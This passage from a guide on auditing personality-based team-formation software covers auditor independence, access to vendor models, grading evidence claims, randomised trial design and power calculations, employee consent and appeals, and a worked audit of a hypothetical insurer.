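| 3 | an organisation that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access |

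Most outside audits of algorithms today get a 2. An employer that hires its own auditor doesn't have to depend on the vendor, but may still want a favourable verdict, especially if it has already signed a contract. It could choose the auditor jointly with worker representatives, agree a fee that doesn't depend on the verdict, and pay someone else to recheck part of the work.

New York bars people from auditing a tool if they helped develop, distribute or use it, or have a financial interest in a company that did, according to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the leading AI developers, also recommends that auditors disclose financial ties, that companies be stopped from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between industry and audit jobs.

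Formal independence doesn't guarantee a useful audit. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined 116 bias audits published under New York's law. Some used scores from a random-number generator in place of real applicants' scores. One auditor passed tools even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. An auditor should therefore publish the method and the rule for passing along with the verdict.

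### Getting past trade secrets

Sloane and colleagues note that a company's own auditors usually see more of a system than outsiders do, but outsiders have more credibility. Vendors often refuse access to protect trade secrets, and secrecy can hide basic mistakes. Raji and colleagues describe how Idaho used an algorithm to set limits on assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. When some people's allowances suddenly fell, the American Civil Liberties Union asked how the state had calculated them and learned that the method was a trade secret. A court ordered disclosure, which revealed that the developers had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of errors and data that made no sense.

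An auditor can learn a lot about a model without seeing its code. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small models and measured how accurately an auditor could estimate the gap between each model's average predictions for two groups. More data and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals. But that access was decisive in another test, in which the auditor had to detect whether a developer had replaced the model's real answer with its answer to a different input.

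These were small models with artificial data, so the exact trade-off may not apply to a commercial product. Still, a vendor can keep its code private and give the auditor an account to submit thousands of invented employee profiles. The auditor should run the software directly, because they can't verify a spreadsheet of results from the vendor. The vendor can also disclose the formula under a confidentiality agreement. If it refuses to provide either the formula or the account, the auditor should treat its claims as unsupported.

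### Grade the claims separately

| Claim | Not enough | Enough to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| The scores measure personality | internal consistency, or data on another version | retest data on this version from similar staff, and agreement with an established questionnaire |
| Team personality predicts performance | ratings by managers who have seen the scores | the formula predicts later results, from another source, in teams that the vendor did not use to build it |
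| Changing the composition changes performance | a correlation or a before-and-after comparison | a randomised trial that includes every team |
| The tool beats cheaper methods | a win over deliberately bad teams | randomised comparisons with lots, skills alone and self-chosen teams |
| Costs don't fall unfairly on some groups | average scores by sex and ethnicity | counts of who gets what, in simulations and in practice |

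The auditor should not average the grades. A tool that scored 3 out of 3 on the first, second and fifth claims and 0 on the other two would average 60%, although nothing shows that it improves teams. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* warns against hiding a serious weakness in this way. It also argues that no single threshold suits every use, because the evidence required depends on how much harm an error would do, whether people can reverse it, and what the alternatives are. Grouping people for a one-day workshop requires less evidence than assigning them to teams for a year.

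### Designing the trial

In each round, before the tool forms any teams, the auditor must randomly divide the staff into pools, one for each method, and randomly divide the projects among the pools. If the tool first picked the combinations it rated highest and the remaining staff became the comparison, it would have an unfair advantage. Each method must then place everyone in its pool, and the trial counts every team.

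The full trial has four methods:

| Method | What the tool shows by beating it |
|---|---|
| Lots, under the same constraints | its formula is better than chance |
| Skills alone | personality adds something to skills |
| Self-chosen teams | it is better than a free method that staff may prefer |
| The tool itself | |

The randomly drawn teams must meet the same constraints as the tool's teams, so if the tool must put a licensed electrician in every team, the random draw must too. Otherwise the tool would get credit for a rule that anyone could apply. The auditor can generate random sets of teams, discard any set that breaks a rule and use the first that passes. If the tool also uses skills, the fairest version of the second comparison is against the same software with personality switched off.

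The company should ask everyone to answer the questionnaire before the draw and give them all the same explanation of how it forms teams. People who decline to answer should stay in the draw, so that every pool has some of them and the tool has to place its share of them.

The outcome must not come from the questionnaire or from managers who know which method formed a team. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also warns against narrow measures that are easy to score but miss the ability in question. Counting the files a team closes, for instance, would reward careless work.

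Before the first draw, the auditor should register a plan with a date stamp that nobody can alter. It should name the main outcome, the smallest gain worth paying for, the end date, and what happens when someone leaves a team. The plan can also fix the order in which the tool is compared with other methods, starting with teams drawn by lot and stopping at the first comparison the tool doesn't win. This avoids a correction for multiple tests. If a manager swaps two people, their teams should still count under the method that first formed them, because swaps will also happen after the trial. Since each team of five produces one result, the analysis should count teams, not employees.

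### How many teams it takes

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. About 80 in 100 such studies would find a significant result if the tool had the expected effect, compared with about 5 in 100 if it had no effect.

A vendor first has to show that its formula predicts performance. Detecting a correlation of 0.10 with 80% power takes about 780 teams, and detecting one of 0.20 takes about 195.

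For a trial with two equally large groups of teams, the number needed in each is roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ gain²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level, 0.84 from the 80% power, and the gain is in standard deviations of team performance. For a gain of 0.24, this gives 15.7 ÷ 0.0576, or about 270 teams for each method. The table again assumes that one standard deviation is worth €50,000 a year:

| True gain | Value per team per year | Chance that a tool team beats a comparison team | Teams needed for each method |
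|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | €5,000 | 53% | about 1,570 |
| 0.24 | €12,000 | 57% | about 270 |
| 0.40 | €20,000 | 61% | about 100 |
| 0.70 | €35,000 | 69% | about 33 |

A firm with 60 teams can put 30 in each half of a trial, which is enough to reliably detect only a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. Hardly anything in the research on team personality suggests an effect that large. If the true gain were 0.24, the firm would have about a 15% chance of detecting it, and the estimate would then be more than double the true gain, because only an observed gain above about 0.5 would be statistically significant. An observed gain of zero would also settle little, since its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.5 to 0.5.

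Good records from before the trial reduce the number of teams needed. If the members' past results correlate with their new team's performance at 0.5, adjusting for them removes a quarter of the unexplained variation, and about 205 teams per method are enough to detect a gain of 0.24. Randomising whole departments increases the number needed, because teams in one department share managers and clients. If 5% of the variation lies between departments and each has eight teams, the trial needs 35% more teams.

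### When a company is too small for a trial

Several firms can pool their teams: twenty firms with 28 teams each would have 560, enough to detect a gain of 0.24. Each firm runs its own draw, and the auditor compares teams only within the same firm before combining the results. Vendors are well placed to organise this because they already know the firms. But the firms must join before anyone knows how well the tool works for them, and someone other than the vendor should hold the data.

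A firm can also reassign its staff repeatedly, with a new draw each time. A firm with 60 teams that reassigns staff every six months would need nine rounds, or four and a half years. The company with forty employees and eight projects would need 68 rounds, or 34 years. The analysis has to account for the same people returning in different teams, and habits from one team may carry over to the next.

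If neither is possible and the vendor has no trial from similar workplaces, the company should not use the tool to assign people. The manager's judgement has never passed a trial either, and a company that runs a trial would do well to test it too. But the manager's method needs no licence or personality data, and the manager knows things about the staff that a questionnaire doesn't cover. The vendor is proposing a change and asking for money, so it should provide the evidence.

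### Managers, consent and appeals

A tool that officially only gives advice may make the decisions in practice. Sloane and colleagues point out that some hiring managers treat software's output as a suggestion while others apply it directly, and that an audit should find out which happens. A log of managers' changes to the tool's proposals helps, but if they never change anything, the proposals could be excellent or nobody could be reading them. To find out which, the auditor can have managers review practice proposals before launch, half from the tool and half random, without knowing which are which. If they approve both kinds equally often, their review isn't screening out bad teams. Asking managers to sketch their own teams before they see the tool's may also make them less likely to defer to it.

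A signed consent form is weak evidence that staff agreed freely when their employer asked them to sign it. It is more useful to let people skip the questionnaire, keep managers from learning who skipped it, and assign those people to teams by skills or at random. Staff should also be told if they are in a trial, what it measures, and when the company will delete their scores.

Appeals need to go to someone who can move the employee to another team. In Idaho, according to Raji and colleagues, even the officials who reviewed appeals felt that questioning the algorithm's result was "beyond my authority and my expertise". An employee who appeals should get a plain explanation and an answer within days, because a correction at the end of a six-month project comes too late to help. The auditor should count appeals and their outcomes by group.

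### Monitoring and updates

*When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) proposes a running record for workplaces that use AI agents, and much of it suits a team-composition tool. The record covers how the work was done before, human reviews and overrides, significant errors, total effort including checking and repairs, and effects on workers' learning and satisfaction. Total effort is easy to overlook. If managers spend a day repairing the tool's proposals, the company should include that day in the total.

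The company should also keep forming some teams at random, perhaps a fifth of them in each round. Comparing the tool's teams with these shows whether its advantage lasts, which a comparison with last year can't do if the work or the economy has changed. A comparison with random groups also revealed the harm to weak students at the Air Force Academy.

An update to the tool can make earlier evidence obsolete. The auditor should keep several hundred sets of questionnaire answers and run them through each new version. A different list of teams is not necessarily a problem, because many sets of teams have nearly equal scores. The auditor should compare the two versions' personality scores and outcomes by group, and check how highly the old formula rates the new teams. If the vendor has changed how it scores people or teams, the tool should go back to trial use until there is new evidence.

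All of this requires version numbers. Gerchick and colleagues struggled to compare New York audits from 2023 and 2024 because they often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed, and because some companies had overwritten the old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. A contract should require a version number, advance notice of updates and the right to stay on the tested version until the retest is finished. The company should archive every audit.

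### One audit from start to finish

An auditor can reach one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies | What would move the tool to the next verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | the scores are unreliable, the vendor blocks testing, or a group loses out and no change prevents it | retest data on this version, proper access, or a corrected formula |
| Use only for voluntary discussion within teams | the scores are reliable, but there is no good evidence that the formula predicts performance | a correlation with later results in new teams |
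| Use only in a trial | the formula predicts performance, but nobody has shown that regrouping people improves it | gains over lots, skills alone and self-chosen teams, with no group losing out |
| Deploy with monitoring | the tool has passed all these tests | an update, a shrinking gain or a new gap between groups moves it back |

In voluntary discussions, employees decide whether to take the questionnaire and what to share, and managers don't receive the scores or use them to assign anyone.

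A hypothetical insurer has 300 claims handlers in 60 teams of five and re-forms the teams every six months. A vendor promises it "higher-performing teams". The insurer and its works council jointly hire an auditor for a fixed fee. They choose files settled without later correction as the outcome, and calculate that a gain below 0.24 standard deviations would not cover the cost of the licence and staff time.

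The vendor first sends a brochure and a list of Cronbach's alphas but refuses to reveal the formula or provide a test account, so the verdict is to reject the tool.

The vendor then signs a confidentiality agreement and opens an account. Its manual describes a 60-question Big Five test with retest correlations of 0.79 to 0.86 among office workers over six months. The formula gives a team a higher score when its least agreeable member is more agreeable and when its members differ less in conscientiousness. Sixty volunteers answer the questionnaire twice, a month apart. The auditor uses their second answers to rescore the 12 teams that the tool formed from their first, and these teams still score higher than 94 of 100 random sets. In simulations, the least agreeable teams contain more men than women, so the insurer agrees to assign complex claims, which often lead to promotion, by lot. The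 tool moves up to voluntary discussion.

The vendor cites a correlation of 0.31 with managers' ratings of 45 teams as evidence that its formula predicts performance. The 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.55, and the managers had seen the scores, so the verdict doesn't change. The vendor then persuades four more insurers of the same size to join a better study. Staff at all five firms answer the questionnaire just before a new round, and the firms form teams as usual. Six months later, the formula's scores for the 300 teams correlate at 0.15 with the teams' results (95% interval 0.04 to 0.26). The link is weak but probably real, so the tool moves up to trial use.

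The trial lasts two rounds at the five firms. The tool forms 300 teams and lots form another 300, under the same rules about shifts and licences. The registered plan sets out what happens next:

- If the whole 95% interval is below 0.24, the insurer stops using the tool for assignments.
- If the estimated gain is at least 0.24 and the whole interval is above zero, the trial goes on to skills alone and self-chosen teams.
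- Otherwise, the firms run another round.

The tool's teams perform 0.05 standard deviations better, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.21. The insurer therefore stops the trial, even though the formula predicted which teams would do well. The formula probably predicted performance because teams with a high minimum score for agreeableness also tend to have a high mean, but regrouping the same people can't raise the average of those means.

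The verdict is to use the questionnaire only for voluntary discussion, and the insurer deletes the scores it collected for the trial. If the gain had been 0.33, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.49, the tool would have gone on to the two remaining comparisons, and the insurer could have deployed it if it had won both. The vendor can submit a new formula, but it will first have to show that the formula predicts results in teams nobody used to design it.
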